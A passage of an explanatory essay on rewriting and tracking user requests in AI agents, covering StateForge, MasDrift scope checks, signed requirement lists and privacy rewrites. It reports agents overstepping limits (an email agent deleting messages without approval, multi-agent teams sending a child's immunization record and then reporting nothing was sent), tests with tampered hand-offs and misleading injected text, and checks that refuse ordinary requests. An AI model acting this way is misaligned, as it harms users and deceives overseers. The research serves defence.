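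Users can see what a rewrite changed without knowing why. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a writing assistant for people who offer mental health support online. The assistant marked the text to change and showed a proposed replacement, but participants had to work out the reason themselves. Long or repetitive suggestions took more effort to read and made it harder to tell changes of substance from changes of style.

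A word-by-word comparison would have the same problem with most rewrites, because nearly every word changes. A comparison by requirement is shorter. For the four-star hotel query, it could read:

- **Dropped:** quiet, free cancellation
- **Changed:** "under 150 euros" to "about 150 euros", "near the conference centre" to "central Lisbon"
- **Added:** four stars, top-rated

This shows the omissions, which someone reading only the rewrite could easily miss. But a model has to find the changes first, and the judges in Kaliutau's test often missed small ones.

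The display also has to leave out trivial assumptions. Sarkar and colleagues had their rewriter rate each assumption high, mid or low for importance to the rewrite and plausibility to the user. A product could use such ratings to mention "four-star" but not the year it added to "12 to 15 May". The weakness is that the rewriter rates its own assumptions, and if it mistakes a guess for a fact, it may never list it as an assumption.

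Users also need to see some changes before the system acts on them. The revised_prompt field, for example, arrived too late to prevent a mistake. For a search, the system can show the changes beside the results, but before a non-refundable booking it should wait for approval. Approving changes takes time and attention, and someone who has to approve every harmless search will probably stop reading the requests.

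### Keeping a list of active requirements

A system can also keep its own record of what the user currently wants. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge to do this for users who change their minds, and tested it on a benchmark called IntentFlux.

IntentFlux takes tasks that have their own scoring methods, such as coding, math and database questions, and spreads each one over a conversation with a simulated user. The user later replaces some values, such as the programming language, and withdraws some conditions. The researchers included a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade. In the hardest conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18 percent of the tasks, compared with 59 percent when it received the final task in one message. Seven other models had similar losses.

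StateForge works in three steps:

1. **Update.** After each user message, a tracker model revises the list of active requirements. If the user switches from Python to Java, it removes Python along with any conclusions that depended on it, such as the choice of a Python library.
2. **Insert.** The system places the list between the earlier conversation and the user's latest message.
3. **Check.** A final step compares the answer with the output format the user asked for and can request another attempt.

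The table gives the mean task score for Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks.

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary | 0.354 |
| A compacted history | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |
| The final task in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge's gain of 0.100 is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.030 to 0.171. The summaries helped little or not at all. A summary can keep both the old value and the new one, so the model still has to work out which applies.

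Even with a perfect list, the model scored far lower than it did with a single message. The model still had the whole conversation, including everything the user had taken back. The old conversation probably hurt its performance, as in Laban and colleagues' tests. An executor might therefore do better with the list and without the old conversation, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

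The study also doesn't show that a list is better than a plain recap. In a new run that gave both methods the same number of model calls and the same token budget, StateForge scored 0.428 and a plain recap scored 0.441, a difference well within the margin of error. The stronger argument for a list is that a person or program can check it item by item.

The main drawback is an extra model call after each user message, but the tracker can be fairly small. One with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. An untrained 2-billion-parameter tracker scored only 0.156, apparently worse than using no list, because it gave the answering model a bad account of what the user wanted. In a separate test, training raised the score of a tracker of that size from 0.266 to 0.445.

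In their study of the email agent, Wang and colleagues showed that a separate list also protects standing conditions when a system shortens its history. They also tried telling the summarizer to look for such conditions, but it still kept fewer than 40 percent of them in ordinary chats. A model may still violate a condition it receives. The email agent sometimes deleted messages without approval even after the user had repeated the condition.

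### Checking actions against the original request

A system can check its result against the original request before it finishes. *ScopeAct* (2026) describes a phone agent that works through a series of smaller tasks, then compares the state of the phone with the original instruction. If the agent finds an unmet requirement, it assigns more work. This check can catch an alarm the agent failed to set, but it comes too late to prevent the agent from sending a message it shouldn't have.

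In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a check that comes before each action. Their benchmark has 600 fictional office tasks in which the user asks for some work and reserves other actions for later approval. In one task, the user wants the agents to validate vendor payments and prepare a batch, but not to issue any payment yet. The agents have the tools for both, and nobody is trying to mislead them.

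Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, teams of equal agents in 0.7 percent, and teams with supervisors in 11.7 percent. But the supervised teams also completed more of the required work. Their rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7 percent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 percent with three.

In one of these tasks, a clinic worker wanted a child's immunization record prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The top supervisor passed this condition on correctly. The next supervisor forwarded an empty message, and two workers under it each sent the record to the school. The final report to the user said nothing had been sent.

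To prevent this, Xu and colleagues keep the user's limits outside the chain of agents. A separate model reads only the original request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a rule for each tool, stating what the agents may use it for and whether they may use it now, only after approval, or not at all. When an agent tries to use a tool, the system compares the actual call with that rule:

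decision = the stricter of the scope check and the approval check

The possible decisions are to allow the call, ask the user, or refuse. The rule never passes through the hand-off, so an empty hand-off can't weaken it.

The researchers compared this with a design that passes the rules from agent to agent and lets each agent narrow but never widen them. The table covers all the multi-agent teams. Changes in completion are in percentage points.

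| Model | Unauthorized actions, no check | Unauthorized actions, check against original | Change in completion, check against original | Change in completion, rules passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
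| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

Passing the rules down eliminated nearly all unauthorized actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls the task required. Agents couldn't predict what later agents would need, so they narrowed the rules too far. Checking against the original lowered completion by an average of 1.6 points and increased token use by 6.6 to 19.3 percent.

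The table understates how well the check can work. The test had no live user and automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers replayed the runs as if the user had refused each time, unauthorized actions fell to at most 0.1 percent of tasks. The system requested confirmation for only 1 to 3 percent of calls, which seems a reasonable demand on the user's attention. But a user who approves everything without reading would lose much of the protection.

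The last row shows why choosing a careful model isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol often dropped or weakened the user's condition when it wrote a hand-off, but Sol workers rarely took the forbidden action, so a developer who tested Sol alone would have missed the problem. When Sol supervised GPT-5.4 Nano workers instead, the rate of forbidden actions in supervised teams without the check rose from 1.0 to 24.9 percent.

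The model that writes the check's rules can misread the request. The rules also come from a fixed request, so the system would need to update them if the user changed their mind. And because the check covers only tool use, it can stop an unwanted booking but not a recommendation for a noisy hotel.

### What a signature can protect

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues went further and used ordinary code to check the final decision. Their fictional tasks involve choosing settings for things like system access or a vendor contract. The procedure has four steps:

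1. The orchestrator extracts each mandatory requirement as an exact quotation, together with a condition that a program can test.
2. A program discards any item whose quotation doesn't appear in the request. It then signs the list with a secret key, so that any later change is detectable.
3. The program checks the signature when the list arrives.
4. It tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to repair it, after which the system refuses to act.

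In the hotel request, "under 150 euros a night" could become the test "price < 150", but a program can't check "quiet" unless someone defines it. The experiment used only requirements that a program could check.

The researchers counted unsafe commits, meaning decisions that took effect despite violating a requirement. When someone tampered with the hand-offs or fed the agents misleading information, Qwen3-8B made unsafe commits in 69.4 percent of runs with an ordinary structured hand-off and 9.0 percent with the signed list. The signed list caught bad decisions but did not help the agents make better ones. Without interference, both designs produced a correct decision in 43.8 percent of runs, and the design with the signed list refused to act in 39.6 percent.

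The code was also a better checker than a language model. Of the same 61 decisions that violated a requirement, the code flagged 78.7 percent and the language model flagged 59.0 percent. The code raised fewer false alarms and ran in microseconds. Including the list in every prompt and attempting repairs added more overhead than running the code. On average, the signed design used 1.25 times as many tokens as the structured hand-off, though that includes the language-model checker, which a real system could leave out.

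Two other models benefited less. The table shows the share of runs with unsafe commits and, in the last column, how often a stricter set of checks refused ordinary requests.

| Model | Structured hand-off, no interference | Signed list, no interference | Signed list, misleading text before extraction | Ordinary requests refused by stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
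| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Without interference, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b rarely violated a requirement, and the signed list made them slightly worse. When the orchestrator extracted a requirement incorrectly, the code enforced the incorrect version. gpt-oss-20b didn't produce a usable list in 22 percent of its tasks. The clear benefit for these models was protection against tampering after signing, where the signed list allowed no unsafe commits.

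A signature therefore protects only what the orchestrator extracted correctly. When misleading text reached the orchestrator before it made the list, unsafe commits rose sharply in all three models, and all of them came from lists that were already wrong when the program signed them. Qwen3-8B also often made the ordinary mistake of listing a preference as a mandatory requirement, which can make the system refuse a good decision.

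Chen and colleagues then added stricter checks before signing, including one for mandatory statements in the request that the list doesn't cover. The checks blocked all the unsafe commits caused by the misleading text. This result is a best case because they based some of the checks on the wording of the attacks they had used.

The refusals blocked less useful work than the table suggests. Of the 22 ordinary Qwen3-8B requests that the checks refused, only 4 would have succeeded. Another 7 would have led to unsafe commits, and 11 would have failed or ended in refusal anyway. The researchers also propose showing the user the extracted requirements before signing when an action is irreversible or affects outsiders, but they didn't test this. The user's review would come at the point where the signature doesn't help.

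### When the original contains private details

Some rewrites are meant to keep part of the original request from the executor. For example, a model on the user's device can remove private details before sending a request to a more capable model in the cloud. Forwarding the original would reveal those details, so the device has to keep the original and check the answer locally.

*LLM-Redactor* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a program replaces each private detail it finds with a placeholder and restores the detail in the reply. This works well for an email address, because the answer rarely depends on which address it is. But if the program detects 95 percent of email addresses, the other 5 percent leave the device.

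Removing details that affect the answer is harder. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed one sensitive statement at a time from 384 prompts, each containing five, and had an automatic judge score the new answers. In requests to carry out a task, removing information about the user's relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19. The scale has no natural unit, and some of these averages may rest on few cases, but the same detail can clearly be essential to one request and irrelevant to another.

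Replacing a detail with an invented one can be worse than removing it. When a task involved health information, removing it scored 14.04 points higher than replacing it with something made up, because the cloud model treated the made-up information as fact. For example, if a rewriter changes "kidney disease" to "diabetes" in a request for a meal plan, restoring the original words in the reply would produce a diabetes diet labelled as a kidney diet. Replacement did slightly better than removal when the user mainly wanted empathy about a health problem.

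Removing a detail may not hide it if another detail reveals the same thing. Liu and colleagues note that someone who removes "I spend my days studying" but leaves "I'm a student" has hidden very little.

A single rewriting prompt may not be enough to protect privacy, preserve detail and keep the request useful. *PrivScope* (2026) found that when one prompt had to do all three, the results were brittle because they depended heavily on the local model's writing style.

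Even so, a careful rewrite can be better than keeping everything on the device. In *Need to Know* (2026), a small local model scored 47.3 for usefulness on medical requests alone and 62.0 when it could also send a privacy-conscious rewrite to a cloud model. With a stronger local model, the gain was smaller, from 60.7 to 66.7.

*Ask Without Telling* (2026) takes this furthest by trying to hide the task itself. The cloud model gives guidance on a disguised version of the task, while the original task, the private values and the link between the two versions stay on the device. The cloud model can't detect that the rewrite has drifted from the user's intent, because that intent is meant to be hidden from it.

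The user should therefore see what the system sent, what it withheld and how that might affect the answer. Suppose someone wants a restaurant for dinner with a boss who has just been diagnosed with coeliac disease. The rewriter could send "gluten-free restaurant" and tell the user, "I left out your boss and the diagnosis, but kept gluten-free." The search needs the dietary requirement but not the diagnosis behind it. If a private detail can't be separated from a requirement, the system should ask the user whether to send the detail or accept a less suitable answer.
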